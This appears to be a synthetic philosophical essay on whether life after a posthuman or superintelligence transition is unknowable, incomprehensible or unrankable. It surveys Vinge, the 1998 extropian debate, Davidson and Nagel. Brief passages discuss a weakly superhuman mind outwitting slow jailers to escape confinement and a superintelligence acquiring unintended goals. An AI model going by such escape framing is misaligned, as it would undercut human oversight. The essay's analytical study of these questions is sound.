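# Posthuman transitions, the incommensurability of values, and the unfalsifiability objection

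## What is claimed about life after a posthuman transition

Some writers on the future of technology claim that people's present concepts and values will no longer apply once minds far beyond human ones exist, or people become such minds. If so, nobody today can know what such a life would be like, or judge whether it would be better or worse than a human one. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described the arrival of such minds as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Critics have answered that the claim is false, that it undermines itself, or that no observation could count against it.

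A posthuman, in this debate, is a being descended from humans or made by them whose capacities or way of life lie far outside the human range. Examples would include a person whose mind had grown a thousandfold and a superintelligent machine, which far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. A posthuman transition can be the change from a world run by humans to one run by posthumans, or the change of one person into a posthuman. Vinge's narrower term "technological singularity" means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the break in our models of the future that he expected to follow.

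### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarizing, so it is unclear how much of the wording was von Neumann's. In the preceding sentence, Ulam reports that von Neumann also worried about values, fearing that people might one day stop prizing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". Von Neumann had already written about prediction in a 1955 article for *Fortune*, and the Institute for Advanced Study reprints a passage from it in *Of Historical Note*. He wrote that experience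 shows that even modest technological changes transform political and social relationships, that nobody can predict these transformations a priori, and that most first guesses about them are wrong.

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of this runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

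Vinge first spoke of a technological singularity on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine, where he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He drew part of his evidence from writing fiction, observing that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

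Vinge's 1993 essay, which began as a talk at a NASA symposium, gave the idea its standard form. It named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that reach it on their own, large networks that reach it together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered the superhuman mind essential. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches.

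The extropians took up the idea next. They were a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to overcome people's biological limits. The movement grew up around *Extropy*, a journal that Max More first published in 1988, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Subscribers to the extropians' mailing list argued about the singularity through the 1990s without settling what the word meant. In December 1996 one of them, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), proposed treating it as a poetic term, no more rigorously accurate than "sunrise". The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a wide public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described the singularity as a period of change, not a single event, and expected it to transform the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, including death.

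By then, the word "singularity" had several meanings. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, found that all careful accounts share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden compares the discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing, and writes that people cannot "understand or foresee" what follows a singularity. Failing to understand is different from failing to foresee, and the black hole also illustrates a third failure, that of concepts. An observer outside the horizon lacks information about events that familiar concepts may describe perfectly well. Those concepts fail at the black hole's centre, the gravitational singularity, where, as Eden notes, quantities such as density become infinite or meaningless. A writer who uses the word "singularity" may mean either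 that we lack information about what follows or that our concepts no longer apply to it.

### Five separate claims

Writers on the subject often run together at least five claims:

1. Unknowability: humans cannot know what follows the singularity. In its strong form the claim leaves them no knowledge of it at all. In its mild form they can know it less well than they could foresee the results of past advances.
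2. Incomprehension: humans cannot understand posthuman minds, even with such minds in front of them to observe and question.
3. Lapse of moral concepts: notions that people now use to judge conduct, such as promise, theft or cruelty, will not apply to posthuman life.
4. No ranking: a human life and a posthuman life are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good.
5. No prior test: nobody can check any of these claims before a transition takes place.

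Each claim in the list can be true while the next is false. Readers may still infer one from another, because a future that nobody can predict may seem impossible to understand, and a mind that nobody can understand may seem impossible to judge.

Vinge thought that a person who lived forever would have to keep growing or end up repeating herself like a loop of tape. He wondered what fellow-feeling her vastly larger mind could have for the one it started from.

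A posthuman's decisions could be unknowable in advance without being incomprehensible. A woman about to receive a larger mind may have no idea what she will do with it, because everything depends on what she discovers in her first week. Yet she could later explain each decision to her brother, who has had no upgrade, and he could follow her, just as people regularly understand discoveries they did not foresee. The opposite combination is also possible. Hal Finney (1998), writing on the extropian list, allowed that the mental life of post-singularity intelligences might lie far beyond anything people can imagine, but thought that people might still predict some of their behaviour, as ants do with humans.

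In another version of the case, the brother cannot understand his sister's thoughts or explanations at all. Before the operation she promised to look after their father, and a year later she either does so or leaves their father to starve. The brother can see which she does. He may wonder whether she had an excuse he cannot grasp, but he is still asking whether she betrayed their father, and "promise" and "betrayal" are still the right words for that question. The moral concepts still apply in this version, even though Incomprehension is true.

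In another version of the example, the woman's mind copies and merges parts of itself, as Vinge expected posthuman minds to do. If this happened often enough, there might be no answer to who had made the promise or who now owed anything to whom. Even then, one of her two lives could be better than the other. If she is in constant pain in her present life and has none in the later one, the later life is better as far as pain goes, and this comparison doesn't rely on the idea of a promise.

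Finally, the two lives may be impossible to rank, and the woman may be able to establish this in advance. She could study a detailed description of each and conclude that neither is better and that they are not equally good, as people do with two careers before entering either. The no-ranking claim would then be true, and the claim that no prior test is possible would be false. Unlike the other claims, the claim about testing concerns what people can find out now, not what posthuman life is like. It could be true even if the woman's friends, duties and pleasures were much the same after the operation, so long as nobody could have established that beforehand.

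An argument for or against one of the five claims therefore does not settle the others. Vinge himself did not hold all five. He thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, but he expected certain notions of ethics to survive in it.

### Two senses of "incommensurable"

People often confuse two of the claims because philosophers use "incommensurable" for both untranslatable concepts and unrankable values. The word means "having no common measure" and comes from Greek geometry. Oberheim and Hoyningen-Huene (2024), in *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, trace it to Euclid's *Elements* and to the side and diagonal of a square. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, credits the discovery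 to the Pythagoreans.

In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that scientists on the two sides of a revolution use different concepts and methods to address different problems, and so never quite make contact with each other's views. Newton's physics and Aristotle's are incommensurable in this sense, as are Lavoisier's chemistry and Priestley's. In Chang's example of a rock rolling downhill, an Aristotelian explains the motion by the purpose of the rock's matter and a Newtonian by gravitational force, and neither explanation can be stated in the other's terms. Kuhn later narrowed the thesis. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* traces the change from a general difference in methods, observations and concepts to a local failure to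 translate certain groups of terms. "Untranslatable concepts" is a convenient name for cases where one group has concepts that the other group's concepts cannot express.

Ethicists use "incommensurable" differently. In *Incommensurable Values*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) apply the word to two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Their example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. "Incomparable values" is the plainer name for this relation, although usage varies. Andersson and Hsieh keep "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds between the options. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit of measurement, and points out that it may still be possible to rank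 them. The Greek example supports her point, since the diagonal of a square is longer than its side even though the two have no common measure.

Neither relation implies the other. The lawyer and the clarinettist can share every concept they have, and it may still be impossible to rank their careers. Conversely, a dog has no concepts into which anyone could translate "mortgage" or "apology", yet few people would hesitate to rank a contented dog's life above that of a human under continual torture. If posthumans thought in concepts that no human language could express, that alone would not show that their lives and ours were incomparable.

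The claim that lives cannot be ranked also needs to specify a standard of comparison before anyone can assess it. According to Chang, one thing can be better than another only with respect to something, such as beauty or well-being. Two lives might be incomparable with respect to happiness but comparable with respect to accomplishment. She distinguishes incomparability from noncomparability. Dreams and the number four have no taste, so a comparison of their tastiness can neither succeed nor properly fail. Something similar might hold if a standard such as well-being applied to human lives but not to posthuman ones. This would be a borderline case on Chang's account, because she requires only that the standard cover at least one of the things compared. But the problem would then be that the standard does not apply to posthuman lives, which belongs with the claim that present concepts lapse.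 Someone who says that human and posthuman lives are incomparable most naturally means that a standard applies to both, but neither ranks above the other by that standard.

### Falsifiability

Critics often call these claims unfalsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, as a black swan would contradict "all swans are white". The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this criterion in 1934 to separate science from non-science, not as a test of meaning, so an unfalsifiable claim can still make sense and even be true.

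Falsifiability is a logical criterion, and it does not specify who could make the refuting observation or when. The claim "No posthuman will ever keep a promise to a human" is falsifiable today because one kept promise would refute it, but nobody can observe one until posthumans exist.

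## Whether greater intelligence makes the future unpredictable

### Vinge's argument

Vinge's case for the unknowability claim starts from how fast living things solve problems. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, and Vinge describes the world as its own simulator in this process, because a new design is tested when an actual animal lives or dies with it. People can try out an action in imagination first, which he thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Computers can run such trials faster still. He concluded that progress will speed up once machines do the inventing, and that each round of Good's intelligence explosion should take less time than the last. He expected the result to differ from the human past as much as human life differs from that of the lower animals.

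So far the argument is only about speed. Vinge calls a mind that thinks as people do, but faster, "weakly superhuman", and argues that nobody could keep one confined. Suppose you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you. A year of your time would take about thirty seconds of theirs, so you could spend years on an escape plan while they had a short conversation. Such a mind would be dangerous but not unknowable, because a person with enough time and paper could retrace any of its thoughts, much as a historian may spend ten years on the events of one week.

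Vinge therefore put more weight on "strong superhumanity", in which the mind differs from a human one in more than its speed. He admitted that it is hard to say what this would be like, but he expected that a dog's mind run at very high speed would not reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Similarly, extra time might not let a human retrace the thoughts of a strongly superhuman mind.

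Vinge uses the term "opaque wall" for a difficulty he had already noticed in writing fiction. By 1993, he said, even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to posthumans.

The argument has two gaps. First, its evidence is analogy, as Vinge himself said when he asked what would happen a month or two after superhuman machines appeared. The dog example makes it plausible that speed cannot always replace quality of mind, but it does not show that any possible mind is to humans as humans are to dogs. Second, we may be able to predict what a mind will do even if we cannot follow its reasons. A dog has no idea why its owner goes to an office, but it may learn when to expect the owner home.

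A better argument for unpredictability uses chess instead of animals. If a novice could predict which move a grandmaster would choose in every position, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the grandmaster. So no player can predict every move of a much stronger one. For the same reason, anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's inventions in detail would already have invented them. This may explain why novelists ran into the wall before others did, since they have to supply their characters' actual decisions. Five years after Vinge's essay, the main question in a debate was whether this argument also rules out other kinds of prediction.

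### The 1998 debate: speed

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and that thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and in September 1998 the discussion moved to the extropians' mailing list for two weeks. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted comments by eight of the participants under the same title.

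The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "singularity" for at least three things: superintelligence, unpredictability, and what he called verticality, meaning technological progress so fast that its curve looks like a vertical line. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if superintelligence and verticality came true but unpredictability did not, people should say that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge had misdescribed it. He regarded that as a question about words, but he was also not at all sure that unpredictability would hold even if the other two did.

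Some simple mathematics supports his separation of verticality from unpredictability. Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, later surveyed models of the singularity and noted that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative one. Whether the feedback Vinge described produces an infinite spike or only accelerating growth depends on the exact equation. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several. Let X be the world's stock of knowledge, and suppose that computer speed V equals e^X. While a fixed number of unaided people do the research, knowledge grows at a constant rate, so X = t and V = e^t, which is the steady exponential growth familiar as Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

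dX/dt = e^X, with the solution X = log(−1/t) for t < 0.

As t approaches zero, X goes to infinity. Moravec came to think that the assumed link between knowledge and computer speed was far too optimistic. With weaker links, the outcome depends on small details. If dX/dt = (1 + log X)·X, then X = exp(e^t − 1), which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm gives X = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

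Each of these equations gives a value of X for every date before the spike. Someone who knew the second equation was correct could predict, to the day, when the world's knowledge would reach a trillion times its present amount, but would have no idea what that knowledge was about. Verticality by itself therefore makes some things about the future easy to calculate and leaves others unknown.

Hanson doubted that verticality would follow from superintelligence. In a post to the list, he took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that growth rates had risen greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. He also argued in his commentary that smarter or faster thinkers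 make calculation cheaper, which raises output once but gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. Hal Finney replied on the list that by 1998 the world's computers might still have been too weak to contribute significantly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad later argued at length that predictions of a rapid rise in machine intelligence rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

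Max More, the founder of *Extropy*, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a human-level thinker running at great speed would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms to change the world. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. So large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. In his reply to the commentators, Vinge said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

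If More is right, people could correct their forecasts as the change went on, which would help a great deal. But his argument is only about the pace of change. A surge would still end with minds far more capable than human ones, and its pace would not affect whether Vinge is right that what such minds would do is unknowable.

A system can also become unpredictable when nothing in it is especially intelligent. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher of a market in which today's price determines how much producers supply tomorrow, which in turn determines the next price. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, so a small error in the starting figures grows exponentially and forecasts fail beyond a certain date, the prediction horizon. If the error doubles each round, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten rounds.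 A superintelligence would face the same limit, so to the extent that the future is chaotic, people's ignorance of it does not result from the gap between human and posthuman minds. Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), cited in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argue further that the complexity of the environment limits predictability, and with it how intelligent any agent can become.

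### The 1998 debate: what people could still predict

Bostrom emphasised that the unpredictability claim is strong, since it means that people know little about the world after the singularity and cannot find out more. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because she could not expect any present action to make the outcome better rather than worse. This unwelcome consequence doesn't make the claim false, so Bostrom had to offer predictions to refute it.

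He thought that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, it should be possible to predict some of what they did from the economics of rational behaviour. His most ambitious proposal, the track hypothesis, goes as follows. The people who create superintelligence, or who become superintelligent themselves, can influence its values. It will not change its most fundamental values merely because it is intelligent, and its technology will be powerful enough to make the world conform to them. So a forecaster can list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is built. Each value defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible, and the world will probably settle into one of these states. If the makers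 cared only about the total amount of pleasure, for example, matter throughout the colonised region would gradually be arranged to produce the most pleasure.

Bostrom conceded that people might know which value would win and still know little else. Working out which physical structure produces the most pleasure could be very hard, and people might have no idea how the resulting experiences would feel. He allowed that posthumans could in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he thought people could still usefully predict many aspects of their behaviour.

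The first step of the track hypothesis is the doubtful one. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake, and he treated that as the exception. His example of an odd but possible goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose that goal, but it could arise by mistake without anyone choosing it. If such mistakes are likely, the forecaster's short list of plausible values leaves out most of the possibilities. Rival makers might also agree on a compromise that no forecaster had listed.

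The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and held that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have reason not to give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. By this standard, anyone who thinks the posthuman future is wholly unpredictable must give every outcome they can describe the same probability. They must think, for instance, that posthumans are as likely to send signals faster than light as not to.

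Nielsen thought physics and computer science already gave grounds for ruling out such outcomes. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and there are good theoretical and empirical reasons to think this is impossible. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Two groups discovered this in 1982 from facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can find new limits on future technology without new physics. In computer science, the Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of a vast logical circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can solve this efficiently, and even for modest descriptions the time and memory needed soon exceed anything physically available, however intelligent the programmer.

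Vinge had toyed with the idea that after a singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that can't be attained. If current physics is even roughly right, the literal version of the strong unknowability claim is false, because people already know some things that posthumans will never do. But these limits have little bearing on most of what people want to know. Knowing that no posthuman will travel faster than light doesn't help a woman predict whether her grandchildren will be alive. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about posthuman politics or economies, since forecasters predict these badly even in the present world.

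Vinge compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot form abstract ideas at all, which people can. He also pointed out that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to reach his views about posthuman minds. If those concepts were useless for that purpose, they could not support Vinge's conclusion that such minds would be very strange. Hanson saw the future as a "fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, as it always has, rather than a wall.

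Finney based his view that people could predict some posthuman behaviour on a comparison with insects. He wrote that insects have no understanding of people, and probably none of anything, so their failure to understand us proves little. A fairer test is whether an insect's model of the world works on humans, judged in the model's own terms. A butterfly's behaviour embodies a simple model in which large animals are possible threats to avoid. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so the model is right about humans in the one respect that matters to the butterfly. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have models good enough to thrive on human bodies and in human houses.

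The comparison is less reassuring than Finney made it sound. A butterfly's model covers a hand or a net but not a pesticide or the ploughing of a meadow, either of which can kill every butterfly in the area. Insects also got their models through many generations of natural selection, which eliminated those whose models failed. People dealing with posthumans for the first time would have had no such history.

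Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on artificial intelligence, argued forcefully for the other side of the debate. He argued that when people picture life after the singularity, they imagine the present world with one change and keep their other expectations as defaults. He traced these defaults to evolution, the physics of large objects and the game theory of mortal agents. A superintelligence would override all of these, he wrote, so the expectations would fail too. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question instead of answering it.

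This is a good warning against careless forecasts. Someone who predicts that posthumans will marry, for example, needs a reason that does not depend on how humans reproduce. But the warning gives no reason to reject forecasts based on causes that would still operate, such as the limits Nielsen described. Yudkowsky himself predicted in the same piece that superintelligences would reshape the Earth and the Sun into computing elements, on the grounds that matter in its present form wastes most of its capacity to compute.

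### Vinge's answer

The commentators surprised Vinge. In his experience, most people doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but these critics mostly granted that and disputed the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones, at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong form of the unknowability claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but it would draw on enormous unconscious faculties. It would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which he found fairly easy to imagine.

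He defended only the mild form of the claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also explained that his metaphor referred to a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, and had never implied that anything becomes infinite. We can still know a good deal when a model fails in this way, since physicists are often able to find the more complicated description.

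Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to this milder wording. He said most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly picture what our descendants might become after a billion years of improving their technology. But he still considered Vinge's suggestion that the same amount of change could happen within a few years radical. Their disagreement was now about dates and growth rates.

The mild claim is plausible, but people in the past also predicted badly. Von Neumann said in 1955 that the social effects of even modest inventions had been hard to predict. If people in 1900 could foresee very little of 1960, the future may not be much harder to foresee than 1960 was. To make the claim precise, Vinge needed to specify which past forecasts he was using for comparison and how well they had done, but he never did.

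Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that people who become more intelligent as a singularity approaches will see further ahead, so for them it will keep receding, like a horizon, and nobody will ever reach it. Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for someone who becomes greater than human, but he doubted that they would always still be the same person afterwards. A child contains everything that the embryo was, he wrote, yet it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has moved along to better things. On either view, the claim that the future is unknowable is about people as they are now, and somebody halfway through a transition might be able to predict much that people today cannot.

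### Predicting results without predicting moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky later gave the reply that best fits the argument about the novice and the grandmaster. He cannot say how Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will play a game, but he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and that Kasparov is good at achieving it. Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He has no idea which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will arrive at the airport.

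Numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a novice is playing a much stronger opponent, who has 30 legal moves to choose from. If the novice has no idea which moves are good, she may give each of them a probability of 1/30, or about 3%. She can predict the result far better. In the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

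1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99,

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. So she should expect to lose almost every time.

We can compare her uncertainty about the two questions using entropy, which a reader applied to predictions of this kind in a comment on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p, measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. For 30 equally likely moves, it is about 4.9 bits. For the result, it is about 0.08 bits if we ignore draws and treat 0.99 as the probability of a loss. By this measure, she is about sixty times more uncertain about the next move than about the result.

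Suppose instead that the opponent picks each move by drawing lots. The novice would still give each move a probability of about 3%, but she would no longer expect to lose. Her forecast of the result therefore comes from what she believes about the opponent's aim and skill, and she can have those beliefs without being able to find a good move herself. Later writers on artificial intelligence call her situation Vingean uncertainty.

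Nobody can foresee the moves of a much better player, but people can still predict the result. Greater intelligence can even make the result easier to predict. It is easier to predict who will win when a novice plays Kasparov than when two novices play each other. Bostrom's track hypothesis similarly identifies the superintelligence's values and predicts that the world will come to satisfy them, without specifying how.

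This reply depends on knowing an agent's goal and having good evidence of its skill, and chess meets both conditions unusually well. The novice knows her opponent's goal because the rules set it, and her opponent's Elo rating summarises many earlier games. Nobody has a comparable record for a superintelligence trying to reshape the world.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but not in the wider world, because she knows it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the wider world has no such familiar limits. Nielsen's physical limits are among the few rules that people could write down for it in advance, and they allow much that no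 human has thought of.

Even when people know an agent's goal, they can predict only what the goal covers. A passenger being driven to the airport can be confident of getting there, but if she doesn't know the route, she can't say whether the car will pass the hospital. Likewise, someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to eliminate malaria, and was able to, could predict that malaria would disappear, but not what else its method would change. Those other changes might matter more to her than the end of malaria.

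If she doesn't know the goal at all, the reply hardly helps her. A passenger who has no idea where the driver is heading cannot work out the destination from his skill. Skill then makes his location harder to predict, because a driver who keeps getting lost will probably still be in the neighbourhood an hour later, while a good one could be anywhere within an hour's drive.

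## Whether humans could understand a more capable mind

According to the incomprehension claim, no explanation could make a human understand what a posthuman was doing or why. Supporting this claim requires a reason to think that some thoughts are beyond a human mind however well they are explained. Unpredictability is not enough, because a passenger who doesn't know where her driver is heading can ask him and understand the answer.

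### Arguments for a limit

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that there may be facts about experience that humans can never grasp. Bats find their way by echolocation, making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. A person can imagine flying at dusk and catching insects in her mouth, but this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel concluded that people can have good reason to believe that such facts exist without being able to state them.

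*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) takes up the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's suggestion that human experience has a self at its centre because a person's senses and limbs belong to a single body. A posthuman swarm of many moving units might have experiences with no such centre, and people might be unable to imagine them.

But Nagel's argument is about what experiences are like, and people can often understand someone's decision without knowing what that person's experiences are like. A woman blind from birth understands why her brother stops at a red light, even though she does not know what red looks like.

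The philosopher Colin McGinn applied a similar idea to theories in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn thought human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection, but it does not teach them about the brain. When they examine brains, they find objects with shapes and positions but no experience. He thought inference could not connect the two, because reasoning from observations of the brain leads only to more spatial concepts. He did not regard the missing property as magical, and he allowed that a differently built mind might grasp it.

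Posthumans might have minds of that sort. But McGinn's point about inference is doubtful, since physicists have reached concepts, such as that of a quantum state, very unlike anything they observe. Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails too, because a monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. But understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand its answer. A ten-year-old can understand the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, yet she may never be able to follow a proof. Dennett's reply also doesn't cover questions that no human has managed to ask.

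### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes no sense. His argument, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a conceptual scheme has a language, and two groups have different schemes only if they cannot translate each other's languages.
2. People who believe in alien schemes say either that a scheme organises the world or that it fits the world. But one can organise only something that has parts, as one organises a wardrobe by arranging the shirts and shoes in it. If aliens organise the same world differently, both languages must be able to refer to many of the same parts, so translators can get started.
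3. If a scheme fits the world, then most of what its users hold to be true is true. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language that is largely true but impossible to translate.
4. We have no grasp of what truth is in a language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of the statement translates the sentence quoted in the first.
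5. So nobody can make sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

Suppose two posthuman machines exchange radio pulses, and an observer cannot connect any of the pulses with the machines' surroundings or with what they do next. She then has no more reason to call the pulses a language than to call static a language. Any evidence that the machines were saying something would also be some evidence of what they were saying.

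Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what people can recognise does not determine what exists. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand Gödel's theorem. If everyone had that mental age, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that they could understand every truth.

Even if Davidson's argument is sound, it rules out only a total failure of translation, which the incomprehension claim doesn't require. A posthuman doctor might talk to people in ordinary English about symptoms and drugs, but also sort patients using a word that no human can learn to use. If the patients she sorted this way recovered far more often than others, people would have good evidence that the word meant something without knowing what it meant.

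Davidson did discuss cases where translation partly fails. He argued that we can interpret someone only if we assume that we agree with her about most things, and that where translation breaks down, no fact settles whether she has different concepts or only different beliefs. If so, nobody could show that the doctor's concepts were different from ours. But her patients still could not follow her reasoning, whether her concepts or only her beliefs were different.

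People may be able to learn a word even if their language has no translation for it. English had no word for the electron before the 1890s, so physicists added one and taught one another how to use it. To show that a posthuman concept is incomprehensible, one would have to show both that it has no translation and that people could not learn it in this way.

### Arguments from general reasoning

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Robin Hanson argued that humans could probably understand a more capable mind. Theorists of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Humans became general systems when they acquired language. A posthuman would also be a general system, unlike Vinge's goldfish. Hanson allowed that the best account of new minds might need concepts that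 nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think these would be impossible to explain to people. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member understands alone.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his case comes from computer science. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. If minds are programs, a more capable mind can differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines.

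A person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level and has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone could in principle work through its arithmetic by hand. If she did one multiplication a second without sleeping, and used each parameter only once, she would finish in about eight and a half years. She would then have the network's output for one position, but might understand the reason for it no better than when she started. Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that people can always find an explanation much shorter than the calculation, which universality does not guarantee.

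Roden reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's by a different argument. He holds that posthumans could be uninterpretable in principle only if the inability to understand them were essential to the human mind, a trait no human could lack. He rejects such essences because scientists seem to explain the origins of species, minds and societies without referring to them. If nothing permanently fixes what humans can understand, there is no definite set of things that humans could never interpret.

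Roden does not conclude that people will understand posthumans. He describes posthumans who think together in a rich, non-linguistic form and so no longer have beliefs or desires that a sentence could express. Unaltered people might not understand them. But he suggests the technology that produced such minds might also produce go-betweens who could think in both ways.

Davidson considered a similar case, in which English speakers could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asked how English speakers could tell that the Saturnians were translating. In the posthuman case, people might have good evidence that a go-between was translating. If she had passed on a hundred posthuman forecasts and all had come true, people would have reason to believe her when she said that the next message had no English equivalent.

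A limit can also be real without being essential to humans. Nothing essential to being human prevents people from running at 100 kilometres an hour, and some altered descendant might do it, but nobody alive can. Similarly, if people could understand posthumans only by rebuilding their own brains, the incomprehension claim would still be true of everyone who had not done so, even though it would be false of humans in principle.

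### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Nobody can question a superintelligence yet, but researchers have tested whether people can learn from programs that play board games far better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in its internal activity and found many close matches, which had emerged during training.

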